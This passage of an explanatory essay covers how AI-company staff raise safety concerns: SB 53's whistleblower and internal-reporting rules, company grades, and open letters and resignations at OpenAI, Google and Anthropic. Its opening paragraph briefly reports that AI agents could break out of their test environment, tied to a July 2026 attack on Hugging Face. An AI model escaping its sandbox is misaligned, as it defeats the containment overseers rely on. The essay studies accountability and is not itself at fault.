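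They illustrate the difference with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that the agents could break out of their test environment and had told a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Under SB 53, a court might have to decide whether the employee could reasonably have expected a billion dollars of damage.

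Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. He and a Democratic colleague had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, but it was not yet clear what AI legislation they would pursue (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

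### Reporting and refusing inside the company

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses.

Anthropic had an internal reporting channel before the law required one. Its 2024 safety policy promised protection from retaliation for staff who reported breaches of the policy, and said reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer would go to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The current policy also lets staff make reports without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer. These are Anthropic's own promises,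 so employees may find them harder to enforce than a statute.

Anonymous reporting has limits. If only four people ran a test, their manager can guess who reported the result. An anonymous reporter also cannot answer questions at the launch meeting, where somebody will probably offer a harmless explanation for the result.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index grades companies on governance and accountability using four measures. Three concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers company structure, so the grades do not reflect whistleblowing alone. The reviewers gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

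The reviewers looked beyond written policies. They thought Meta's was reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They found no clear reporting channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. The institute's survey included 16 questions about whistleblowing, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return it, so the reviewers had less evidence about them.

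A report also needs to reach someone who is not responsible for the launch. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on whether they included an executive in charge of risk. The median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and no other company scored above 25%. Neither assessment measured how often a report changed a release.

An engineer can also refuse to do the work. California law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, but most releases that worry staff are legal. The company can usually give the task to somebody else. Refusal has more effect when few people can do the job, as is often the case at frontier AI developers. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that many of these jobs call for doctorates, which take years to earn, so companies cannot quickly recruit more people with the right training. A specialist who refuses to finish a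 safeguard might delay a launch, but might also lead managers to launch without it.

### What letters and resignations achieved

Several public protests at AI developers changed something, but none is known to have delayed or stopped the release of a model:

| Case | What happened at the company afterwards | Known effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left | None |
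| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns | None |
| Resignations of Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | No known change in response | None |
| Google researchers' letter, April 2026 | Google reached a new agreement with the Pentagon | Not about a release |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, September 2026 | No known change in response | None |

The first letter was by far the most effective. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed the letter, threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. He returned less than a week after his dismissal.

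Nearly everyone signed, so the board risked losing most of the company's staff. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made leaving much easier and their threat to quit credible. Staff also had a financial reason to sign, since a sale of their shares was pending. They were not asking OpenAI to delay a model, and by succeeding they removed directors who had just shown they would overrule the chief executive. The episode is strong evidence that technical staff can force a decision when they act together, but it does not show that they would do so for safety.

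Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024, six of them anonymously. They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. They asked companies to accept four principles:

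- Companies would not use agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
- Staff could report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism.
- Companies would not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had already released most former employees from its non-disparagement agreements in May, so the letter did not cause that change. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024, and SB 53 then required an internal channel much like part of the letter's second principle. The letter may have helped bring about both the policy and the law, though several groups had lobbied for SB 53. The signatories asked for safer ways to object and did not oppose any particular release.

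Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, but not supervisors. A demand to end gagging clauses fits that description fairly well, but a letter saying that a model endangers the public may not.

In an April 2026 letter, hundreds of AI researchers at Google urged chief executive Sundar Pichai not to provide the company's AI for classified American military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). In May the Pentagon announced new agreements with eight companies, including Google, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The objections may have influenced the terms, but they did not persuade Google to decline. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the researchers had not collectively threatened to leave.

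The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to give workers that kind of collective leverage. It aims to help them "hold a company to its safety commitments", The Irish Times reported. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the group in September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She encouraged people still in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, but it attributed those decisions to security incidents and internal tests. The timing alone doesn't show that the coalition influenced them.

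*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop work together if a set condition is met, so that nobody would have to stop alone. Signing would be a stronger signal than an open letter because signatories would be promising to make a sacrifice. But they would give up little until the condition was met, and some might then back out. OpenAI's staff had jobs waiting at Microsoft in 2023, whereas researchers who stopped work for safety reasons could lose pay and unvested shares with no other job lined up.

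Of the ways to object, resigning requires the greatest personal sacrifice from most people. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not ask Anthropic to withhold a model. About two weeks later, the company revised its safety policy to remove its promise to pause. His resignation did not prevent this change, nor did it cause it, since Anthropic had presumably begun the revision before he left.

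Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned the same day and explained why in the New York Times. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT because she feared it would give the company an incentive to exploit what people confide in the chatbot. Her objection was much more specific than Sharma's, and she suggested other ways to pay for wide access. But OpenAI began testing advertisements on the day she resigned. An objection made public on launch day comes too late to affect the launch, though it can still influence later versions.

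A resignation can also matter outside the company. After Coxon left, Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations into AI, although Congress had passed no law in response by early November. Staff had already been making the same points privately, and one of his former colleagues wrote that he had taken "the group chat public".

### Why success is hard to see

Public cases overrepresent objections that failed, because those that succeed may leave no public trace. Suppose an engineer reports a weak safeguard, a colleague fixes it, and the company releases the model a week late. The engineer has no reason to resign, and the company has no reason to mention the episode. If the company ignores her instead, she may eventually go to a journalist.

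Suppose staff at one company raise 100 serious concerns, of which 5 become public, and 1 of those 5 changes a release. If 30 of the 95 private concerns also change a release, objecting works 31% of the time. If only 2 do, it works 3% of the time. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because they see one success in five public cases either way.

Resignations are also hard to assess because each one serves as a warning but also removes someone who could object internally. After Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, he could no longer object at OpenAI's meetings. If a later model has a flaw that a departed researcher would have caught, nobody will attribute the flaw to the resignation.

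The threat of resignation may work even when nobody leaves. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused some of its work. If executives agreed with him, those researchers influenced the decision by being willing to leave, though a count of letters or resignations would not include that influence.

SB 53 will produce some new evidence. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The annual report will cover only disclosures that reach the office, and the law doesn't require the Attorney General to state whether any company changed a release. A low number of disclosures could mean that staff have few concerns, that companies resolve them internally, or that people are afraid to report.

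The companies will have better records. Large developers must already investigate anonymous reports, give monthly updates and inform their directors. For each concern, they could also record when someone raised it, what that person asked for, who made the decision, and whether the company delayed the model, added a safeguard, rewrote a policy or did nothing. The record should include concerns raised openly with managers, and show whether the person was still at the company two years later. An outside assessor could check the entries and publish totals without naming anyone.

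The assessor would also need to compare releases that drew objections with releases that had similar test results but drew none. If the company delayed both equally often, the test results probably explain the delays and the objections had little effect. If it delayed the disputed releases more often, staff would have good evidence that objecting works, and a reason to stay and object again.
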